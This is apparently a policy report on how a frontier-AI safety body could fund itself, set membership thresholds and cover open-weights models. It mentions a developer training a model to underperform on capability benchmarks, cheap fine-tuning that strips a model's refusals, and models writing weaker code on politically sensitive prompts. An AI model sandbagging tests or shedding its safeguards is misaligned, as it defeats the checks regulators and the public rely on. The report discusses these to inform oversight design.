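If US spending on computing power came to $400 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $400 million, more than 130 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Hiring 200 engineers at $1 million each would use half of that, leaving the rest for testing and other staff.

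The levy would stop outsiders from free riding on the body's budget, but they could still free ride on the members' safety work. A lab that spends $10 billion on computing power would pay $10 million whether or not it followed the rules. In the ten-firm case, if dues made up a tenth of each member's safety spending, replacing them with a levy would reduce the gain from leaving only from 0.8 to 0.7.

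A designer could turn the levy into a membership condition by refunding part of it to developers that comply. With a 1% levy and a refund of 0.9 percentage points, the same lab would pay $100 million if it stayed out and $10 million if it complied. Thomas doesn't propose this refund, which would make the body's income depend partly on how many labs fail to comply.

### Government purchasing

The federal government can refuse to buy AI from developers that stay outside the safety body. The president can order much of this without Congress, so it could start sooner than a law governing AI releases. OpenAI proposes that agencies ban from government devices any frontier system that has not had a recognised safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, agencies would also refuse products that rely on such systems.

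The rule about products extends the condition beyond the labs. A software company that sells to the Pentagon would have to check which model its product uses, even if it had downloaded the weights for free. The developer of those weights might never apply for an evaluation, so the software company would have to arrange one or switch to another model.

A developer can avoid a condition on government purchases by giving up those sales. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million in 2025. Split among several suppliers, that is a small loss for a company that can gain months on its rivals by skipping tests. A developer could also submit a special government version for evaluation and sell a riskier one to everyone else, unless the rule covered all its models.

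The condition would be stronger if states, hospitals and banks copied it. They may well do so to avoid judging models themselves, provided they trust the body's approval.

### Why insurers can't make AI developers join

Ordinary business insurers moved to limit their coverage of AI in 2025. In November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

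Specialist firms began to fill the gap. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by poorly performing AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. These products mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI tools and are not designed to cover a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower.

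No US law appears to require a frontier developer to carry such insurance. OpenAI's blueprint, which builds on frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, lists seven requirements for a national framework, and insurance is not among them. Google, Hassabis and Thomas don't propose compulsory insurance either, although Trout does, as discussed in the previous section.

Without such a law, an insurer can only refuse to sell a policy or charge more for it. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim, an expected cost of $5 million a year. It dislikes the risk enough to pay up to $7 million a year for cover, and an insurer offers it for $6 million. Losing that cover would leave the lab only $1 million a year worse off. If the insurer requires the lab to join a safety body, which would cost it $3 million a year, the lab will go without insurance.

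A small developer has even less reason to buy insurance. If it has $20 million in assets, a $500 million claim would bankrupt it, but its shareholders would lose only what they had invested. It makes no sense for the firm to pay $6 million a year to protect $20 million against a 1% chance of a claim. Insurers will therefore find it hardest to influence the firms that are least able to pay for the harm they cause.

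Nuclear operators can't make this choice, because the NRC requires property insurance, which they buy from NEIL. Under a similar law for AI, labs could still avoid joining the safety body by buying from an insurer that didn't require membership. The law would need to set a minimum amount of cover and make membership a condition of every qualifying policy. It would also have to stop a lab from setting up its own poorly funded insurer to satisfy the rule on paper.

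Even without a law, insurance could give some AI developers a reason to join a safety body if customers asked their suppliers to carry it. A hospital whose own policy excludes AI claims may insist that its supplier be insured, and the supplier's insurer could then ask whether the model's developer is a member. This would matter to developers that sell to large businesses but have little effect on those that give their models away.

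### Benefits for members and the Defense Production Act

A safety body can also attract developers by offering benefits. The most obvious is protection from antitrust law, but this appeals most to labs that already want to cooperate, because a lab that prefers to set its own rules gains little from permission to agree on common ones.

The protection also has to depend on membership. OpenAI asks for legal certainty that would let frontier developers share threat information and testing methods, without tying this to membership of any body. That may be good policy, but a lab could get the protection without joining.

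Classified test results are harder to get elsewhere. A body working with intelligence agencies could tell a member exactly how its model might help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They also warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, which is a reason not to share the most sensitive details with every member.

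Withholding safety information from outsiders also makes them more dangerous. If a member discovers a way to steal model weights, the public is safer when every developer hears about it. The body could send urgent warnings to all developers and reserve detailed help with testing and repairs for members, though this would make membership less valuable.

Governments could reward members with lighter duties under other laws, for example by accepting the body's audit in place of their own. This would save a lab from paying for several audits of the same model. The reward should depend on passing the audit, because the chemical industry's experience suggests that members can face fewer inspections without polluting less.

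Thomas combines some of these benefits in an interim plan that doesn't need a new statute. It relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

1. The president uses the act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers, which protects their cooperation from antitrust claims.
2. The developers form an early version of the safety body and write testing guidelines.
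3. CAISI reviews and approves the guidelines.
4. Federal agencies buy AI only from developers that follow them.
5. Congress later makes membership compulsory.

The plan could start quickly, but until the last step a lab that refuses to join would lose only its government sales, the antitrust protection and a say in the guidelines. The president who sponsors the agreement, or a successor, could also end it.

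Thomas expects developers to join early because the norms they write are likely to last once Congress makes the body official. Large labs with lawyers, security staff and contacts in Washington are best placed to join in the first year. A startup that reaches the frontier three years later would have to follow rules that its biggest competitors wrote before it had a vote.

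## Drawing the membership line so that startups are treated fairly and none slip under it

The body's membership line determines when a startup gets a vote and when it starts paying for audits. Including every small developer would burden firms whose models can do little harm, but including only the largest developers would leave out a startup with a dangerous model.

### Four ways to decide who must join

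Lawmakers mostly draw the line by training compute, usually at 10^26 operations. Developers can work out how much compute a model will use before training it, so they know early whether the rules will apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can train on this scale, and only once or twice a year, so most of the industry falls below the line. But compute doesn't measure how much harm a model could do.

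A capability test comes closer to measuring harm. Hassabis would have the standards body choose a set of benchmarks, and any lab whose model passed certain scores would count as a frontier lab. Google wants to test whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But nobody knows a model's score until someone tests it, so the body needs another rule for deciding whose models to test. A developer that wants to stay out could also train its model to do badly on the benchmarks.

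Revenue and spending are easier to check, and they pick out the firms that can afford to comply. But a company with little money can still build a dangerous model. New York's original law applied once a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute overall and more than $5 million on any one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that lawmakers had chosen compute spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The final version nonetheless uses revenue, to match California's law.

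An official could also name developers case by case. Thomas wants this power for newcomers that have plainly organized themselves to evade the rules, and it could also cover a small lab with an unexpectedly dangerous model. The power would make it hard for firms to plan, and an official who disliked a company could abuse it, so each decision should come with written reasons and a right of appeal.

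### The lines in current laws and proposals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) set the pattern for later bills. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) uses the same thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold but sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending.

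| Law or proposal | Who falls under it | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations | those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | same | same |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | same | same |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | same | large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months; very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
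| Google's proposal | 10^26 at first, then a capability test | no size tiers |
| Thomas's proposal | 10^26 or more at first, then a capability test, plus case-by-case designation | no size tiers |
| Hassabis's proposal | labs whose models pass benchmark scores that the body sets | no size tiers |

The state laws apply from the start of training, and they count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. They don't cover companies that only host or deploy other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York.

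Few models are known to have crossed the line. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI that found three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen with between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since the top group includes nothing from Anthropic or Google, and labs seldom publish their training compute. Another Epoch AI count found 33 models at or above 10^25, nearly double the roughly 18 that CSIS reports.

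California raised its revenue threshold under political pressure. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to the committee's later analysis, lawmakers then raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, the National Law Review reports.

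Each of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers requires both high revenue and high spending. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended the spending test as a way to reach a handful of companies and spare startups. Because of the revenue requirement, however, a lab that spent $12 billion of investors' money on AI in three years and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, alongside a startup that had only just crossed the compute threshold. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would close this gap.

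### How a capable model can stay below 10^26

The estimate of six operations per parameter per token counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many recent models leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. Suppose a startup trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fourteenth of the 10^26 line. Trained on the same text, the model would need roughly 556 billion active parameters to reach it.

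Staying below the line is also much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by multiplying the hours of chip time it needs by the rental price. Assuming Nvidia H800 chips running at 15 to 35% of their peak speed and rented at $2 an hour each, the startup's final training run would cost $12 million to $27 million, while a run of 10^26 operations would cost $160 million to $375 million.

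The six-operation estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the good attempts. The state laws count this compute, but even if it doubled the startup's total, the model would reach only a seventh of the line.

The startup could also have trained its model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. The estimate ignores the compute that went into the larger model, and the state laws don't clearly count it either. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, probably because DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed lawmakers in January 2025, but the state dropped that provision. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models that developers make in other ways.

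Compute used to run a model matters too, because a model can do better by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 with enough of this extra compute. The saving must vary a lot between tasks, and someone has to pay for the extra compute each time. Still, no existing threshold counts it, so a customer with a large budget could make a model below the line far more capable than its training compute suggests.

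DeepSeek's R1 shows that a capable model can fall under the line. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the line. Yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more models like it. If each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, the largest models' lead over smaller ones will shrink. A new training method could restore that lead, so the argument is a reason to watch small models rather than a firm forecast.

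When he vetoed a California AI bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom warned that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't solve the problem and says only that such models may need further legislation.

It is hard to say which way the line should move. Compute for the biggest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed line will catch more models each year, as Epoch AI warns. A body that wants only the few largest developers as members has to keep raising it. But developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 7.2 × 10^24 in under four years, and a body worried about that capability would have to lower its line. The FRONTIER Act requires officials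 to consider these efficiency gains, but lets them only raise the thresholds.

The body could use training compute to decide which models to test, and capability to decide which developers join. For example, it could pay for a short test of every model trained with more than 3 × 10^24 operations, to measure how much the model can help with hacking and biological weapons. A developer whose model scored low would have no further obligations until its next model. Testers would have to give each model plenty of time and several attempts, since a customer could do the same. Epoch AI has counted 33 models above 10^25 operations, so this lower threshold would mean testing dozens of models and perhaps hundreds, and the test would have to be cheap.

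Both the screening test and the membership line depend on honest compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules rely on developers' own reports. A developer might also spread its training across many small data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or taking the more intrusive step of monitoring smaller clusters.

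### What joining or staying out costs a small developer

Nobody knows what membership would cost a startup, so suppose that an audit and a few extra staff come to $3 million a year. That is 0.03% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 11 to 26% of the cost of the final training run for the startup in the example. Thomas argues that the costs of taking part are very small compared with the cost of frontier-scale compute. He is right about firms that train at 10^26 operations, for which $3 million is at most 2% of the cost of the run, but his argument would be weaker if the membership line were much lower.

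Good auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If the largest labs hire the few qualified firms first, a startup could miss its deadline through no fault of its own.

Delay may hurt a startup more than fees do. A large lab can sell its existing models during a 30-day review. A startup with one model and eighteen months of cash spends about an eighteenth of that cash while it waits, and more if the testers serve bigger members first. The body should set a deadline for each review and publish how long reviews take for large and small firms.

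Exemption has drawbacks too. An exempt startup saves the $3 million but may lose customers who want an approved model, and it has no say in rules that will bind it if it grows. Other developers and the public remain exposed to its accidents, which could do as much damage as a large firm's.

Startups gain little from a vote if the large labs can always outvote them. Thomas would have members elect the industry's representatives on the board, though he accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at first. If the body had six large labs and ten startups, the startups could win every elected seat under one vote per firm, but might win none if votes depended on compute. FINRA's by-laws reserve three seats for small firms, three for large firms and one for mid-size firms, and an AI body could also reserve seats by size.

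Incumbents can gain from moving the line in either direction. A lower line puts audit costs on their small rivals, while a higher one keeps them from voting. Thomas would therefore have the supervising agency control the line, with the industry body only advising. Google would let either the industry body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write the capability test, and Hassabis leaves the benchmarks to the body. Thomas's arrangement is safer but not foolproof. The SEC controlled the exemptions from FINRA membership and still took decades to close the one for trading firms.

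### Graded duties, fees and notice

The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about serious incidents. A large developer would also write a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A very large one would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continually, and that organisation would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time.

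These tiers spare small firms a lot of paperwork, but they also give a startup lighter safety checks even if its model is as dangerous as Google's. It would be better to set the paperwork by the size of the company and the tests by the danger of the model. A startup whose model can help someone make a biological weapon should pass the same safety test as Google, but it doesn't need a compliance department like Google's.

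Fees can vary with size too. Illinois will charge each large developer a "pro rata share" of the cost of running its law, but hasn't specified what the share is proportional to. That choice matters a great deal to a small member. Suppose a body needs $50 million a year from nine labs that each spend $10 billion on compute and a startup that spends $200 million. The startup would pay $5 million if fees were split equally, but about $111,000 if they were proportional to compute spending. Thomas's levy on computing providers would have much the same effect as proportional fees.

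Growing firms also need warning before the rules apply. A developer that newly qualifies as large under the FRONTIER Act would have at least 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor, and Illinois allows at least 90 days for the audit. That is little time to build a safety team. Latham & Watkins advises firms nearing the thresholds to start preparing well in advance.

The body could ask developers to notify it once they plan a training run at a quarter of the membership line. A firm whose runs doubled in size every six months would then have about a year to prepare. During that year it could get free advice and comment on draft rules, and it could vote once it started the run that would take it over the line.

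### Models that developers keep for internal use

A model can be powerful enough to worry a government before the public can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that this prompted the White House to explore reviewing the most capable models before release. A membership line tied to public release would miss a lab that used such a model only internally. It might even encourage labs to keep their best models internal so they could avoid joining.

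The state laws partly cover models used only internally. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. A large developer must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use and send the state's emergency office a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

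Smaller developers don't have these duties. A lab well-funded by investors but with no revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and California would require little more of it than incident reports, truthful statements about risk and protection for whistleblowers.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. This power would apply to frontier developers of any size. But it wouldn't cover a model below 10^26 operations, and the secretary would have to know about the danger to use it.

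Google's proposed body would count a lab with an unreleased frontier model as a member, but wouldn't require a safety attestation until the lab releases a model. Thomas's rule that models used internally must also pass the tests would need a definition of "internal use", since researchers start using a model as soon as they test it. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

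A clearer rule would have three stages. The developer would notify the body when it starts training a model. The model would then have to pass one safety test before it can work on the company's own code or reach the internet, and another before release. Labs would object that the first test slows their research and exposes their secrets. Examiners could reduce the exposure by working on the lab's premises, but some delay is unavoidable if the test is to come before the danger.

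### Signs that developers are avoiding the line

A designer should decide in advance which signs would suggest that the membership line is failing. These signs would justify an investigation, though most could also have innocent causes.

- Models cluster just under the line. If developers report twelve models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only two between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, some firms are probably stopping short or undercounting. The body can compare their figures with the bills from their computing providers.
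- A developer's revenue stays just below a threshold, or its AI spending moves to a partner that the law doesn't count as an affiliate.
- Outsiders' models do as well as members' models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The line is then in the wrong place, even if every firm has reported its compute honestly.
- Labs wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, while their own staff use more and more of their computing power.
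- Startups repeatedly sell themselves to large members shortly before they would have to join. The costs of membership may be too high for them to stay independent.
- Members ask for a change in the line just as a new rival approaches it.

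## Binding developers who release model weights

A safety body can threaten a closed lab with the loss of its product, because the lab or its cloud provider can switch the model off. This threat has little effect on a developer that has already published its weights. Anyone who downloaded the model has a copy that nobody can take back, and can remove its safeguards with further training. The developer may also have no customers, revenue or office in the country where people use the model.

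According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's customer support assistant runs on customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weights models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Its servers are in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. If an American safety body expelled Alibaba, the assistant would keep working.

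A rule meant to cover such a model therefore has to bind someone besides the developer, like the company that hosts it or the business that uses it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are only months behind closed ones, so they matter more to a safety body than they would if the lag were years. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, using a general index of capability. Benchmarks may slightly overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train towards.

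The estimates for hacking are similar. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks, though neither finished the hardest one. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a slightly longer lag.

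An open model that lags closed models by a few months can still be much less capable. Shortly after Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was large because closed models had improved so quickly.

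Politicians who have looked into this are slightly more worried. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weights models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report describes a new Zhipu model that, according to an American lab, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release only five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry's estimate, also based on a Zhipu model, is only a month or two longer.

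If these estimates are right, a safety body that binds only closed labs can delay the public's access to a dangerous capability by roughly half a year. The delay doesn't remove the need to cover open models, but it gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses that closed models find. The closed labs' test results also show everyone what open models will soon be able to do.

### What developers could do before release

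The best time to act is before the weights are public. A law could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and to withhold the weights if the model is too dangerous. Such a law would work on developers with staff and assets in the country, such as Meta and Nvidia.

At present, developers decide for themselves how much to test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some had robust safety procedures while others had no structured framework. Mistral, a French company, had published a framework for moderating what users type but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta had a fuller framework but released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against it. As a result, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The evidence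 dates from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so some companies may have improved since.

Developers can also put conditions in their licences, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Developers abroad could ignore a law on testing before release, and governments have few ways to punish them. Zhipu is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can export to it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing more Chinese labs as a way to block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's listing hasn't stopped people from downloading its weights.

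The European Union's AI Act covers open models before release but exempts them from some duties. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can skip both sets of documentation if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

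The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, as a closed lab must. DeepSeek's R1 is below that threshold, so it would keep the exemption unless the European Commission decided that its capabilities made it a systemic risk.

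Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is also ineligible for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires large users to buy a separate licence. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate their own agreements. Models released under those licences would probably not qualify at any size.

Even a developer that accepts all these duties will struggle with the ones that apply after release, because it can't see what people do with their copies. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice allows for this difficulty by encouraging open developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

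### What download sites and hosts could do

Many people get open weights from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A law could make such sites hold back a large new model until it has passed a safety test, and remove any model that fails. This would affect foreign developers too, because a site can refuse an upload from anywhere.

The weakness is that weights are ordinary files. Someone can post them on a Chinese site or a file-sharing network, and removing a model doesn't remove the copies people already have. Testing every model would also be expensive. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) lists more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face alone, according to longform.social. If a short test cost $5,000, testing 100,000 models would cost $500 million. A site would have to test the original models and check only the most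 popular or most suspicious derivatives.

Hosts are a better place to apply a rule, because the most capable open models are too big for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The table shows how much memory models of different sizes need when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common.

| Total parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
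|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | an ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | a good gaming graphics card |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 336 GB | 5 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 18 such chips |

The largest models also need memory for the conversation, so these figures are minimums. A wealthy hobbyist could run such a model slowly on cheaper memory, but most users will rely on a host.

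A law could bar hosts from offering a model that hasn't passed a test. It could also require them to watch for misuse and to stop serving a model if testers discover a new danger. These duties would restore much of the control that a closed lab has over its own model. They would not cover hosts abroad or small models run on private machines, and they would be hard to apply to customers who rent only the chips and load the weights themselves.

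### What businesses and individual users could do

A business that uses an open model has an address and assets, so a regulator can locate and fine it. A law could require the business to use only approved models and to record which model each of its products uses.

The second duty is harder to meet than it sounds. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A bank whose programmers used Cursor could easily have used a Chinese model without knowing it.

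For their report, the House chairmen investigated Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, and found that American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading closed models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the main sharing site over a year. The best American open model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove.

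Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations. Several would affect businesses that use open models:

- a standard for recording where a model came from;
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure;
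- systematic government testing of Chinese models.

The first two would help any safety body, because nobody can enforce a rule about models without knowing which ones a company uses. The ban is more debatable because it depends on a model's country of origin. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model but allow a dangerous open model from elsewhere. The chairmen argue that ordinary tests can miss hidden behaviour. Independent researchers found, for example, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That may be reason enough for a power station to avoid models from a hostile state, even if they pass every test.

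Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had discussed a milder rule, which would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would embarrass some well-known brands, but most customers would probably not care which model a company uses.

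Individual users are the hardest to reach. The law can punish them for what they do with a model, but no government can realistically check what people run at home. Thomas argues that this matters less than it seems because businesses account for most use and much of the risk. This is plausible for everyday harms such as bad advice or leaked data, but not for deliberate attacks, because attackers won't check whether a model is on an approved list. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

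### Thomas's registry of cleared models

Thomas offers the most developed plan for open weights, which would make businesses responsible for the foreign open models they use. The government agency that supervises the safety body would keep a public registry of cleared models, and businesses could deploy only those models. Businesses would follow the agency's rules without becoming members of the body, so they would have no vote in it.

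Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a new model and an American travel company wants to use it for customer support.

1. The lab releases the weights and has no contact with any American regulator.
2. The travel company sees that the model isn't on the registry and submits it.
3. The agency tests the model at public expense.
4. The model fails. The travel company proposes a fix and pays for a second test.
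5. The repaired version passes, and the agency adds it to the registry.
6. The travel company trains the model further on its own customer conversations. It then declares, under penalty, that it has not done so in a way that weakens the safeguards or increases dangerous capabilities.
7. The company puts the model to work.

The third step could be fast. The British and American institutes published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, although it was preliminary and covered only hacking. Public testing also saves hundreds of businesses from each paying for the same test.

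The fourth step has a free-rider problem. Once the travel company has paid for the repair, its rivals can presumably use the repaired version for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. The agency could make later users share the cost. If the repair and the second test cost $2 million and 20 companies used the model, each would pay $100,000.

The lab itself might also submit the model. Thomas may be too pessimistic in assuming that open-weights developers have no incentive to comply. The House chairmen believe that China gives models away to win global market share and make foreign companies depend on them. If so, Chinese labs want American businesses as users and would lose something if they were excluded from the registry.

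The declaration in the sixth step is weaker than it looks, because a company can damage a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did this through seemingly harmless training, and standard tests often missed the damage. Thomas's wording could be read to cover only deliberate weakening, in which case accidental damage would break no rule. If it also covers accidents, a company could unknowingly sign a false declaration. Repeating a short version of the agency's test after any further training would be safer.

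Somebody also has to check the declarations. If a company saves $200,000 by lying and inspectors check one company in 50 each year, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make lying unprofitable. Inspectors could improve their chances of catching a false declaration by comparing a company's model with the registered weights, or by rewarding outsiders who, like the independent developer in the Composer 2 case, identify an undeclared model.

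The agency should test a model both with its safeguards in place and with them removed. Bot Mutiny reports that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The test with safeguards is therefore useful for judging how the model will behave in an honest company's hands, but of little use for judging what a criminal could do with it. The test without them measures that, though if the result is alarming, keeping the model off the registry will not take it away from criminals. The agency should publish both results, the first as a guide for businesses and the second as a warning to everyone who has to defend against the model.

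The agency will sometimes need to remove a model it has already cleared. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. The agency would need to give businesses some time to switch, unless the danger was urgent.

### The case for openness, and the replies

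Opponents of these rules argue that open weights make AI safer because any researcher can study an open model without asking its developer for permission. Even the AI Security Institute, which worries that open models can help hackers, counts safety research among their benefits. It also mentions private hosting, which lets a hospital, for example, run an open model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building.

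Open weights also limit the power of the few leading companies and of any government that can pressure them. When US export controls made Anthropic disable Fable 5 in 2026, its customers lost access to it. A business with its own copy of an open model doesn't face that risk.

An industry body run by closed labs has a conflict of interest, because open models are their cheapest competitors. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Closed labs would benefit from an expensive test even if it made no one safer. This helps explain the fear, reported by 李, that SAFA will shut out open-source developers.

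The government has done little to calm this fear. The White House finished the framework for its voluntary reviews in August 2026 and previewed it to selected companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from that group, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs.

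Strict rules in one country could also backfire. If American developers stopped publishing capable models, businesses that wanted open weights would have even more reason to use Chinese ones. The House chairmen, who are among the politicians most alarmed by Chinese open models, want an American open-weights programme, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models.

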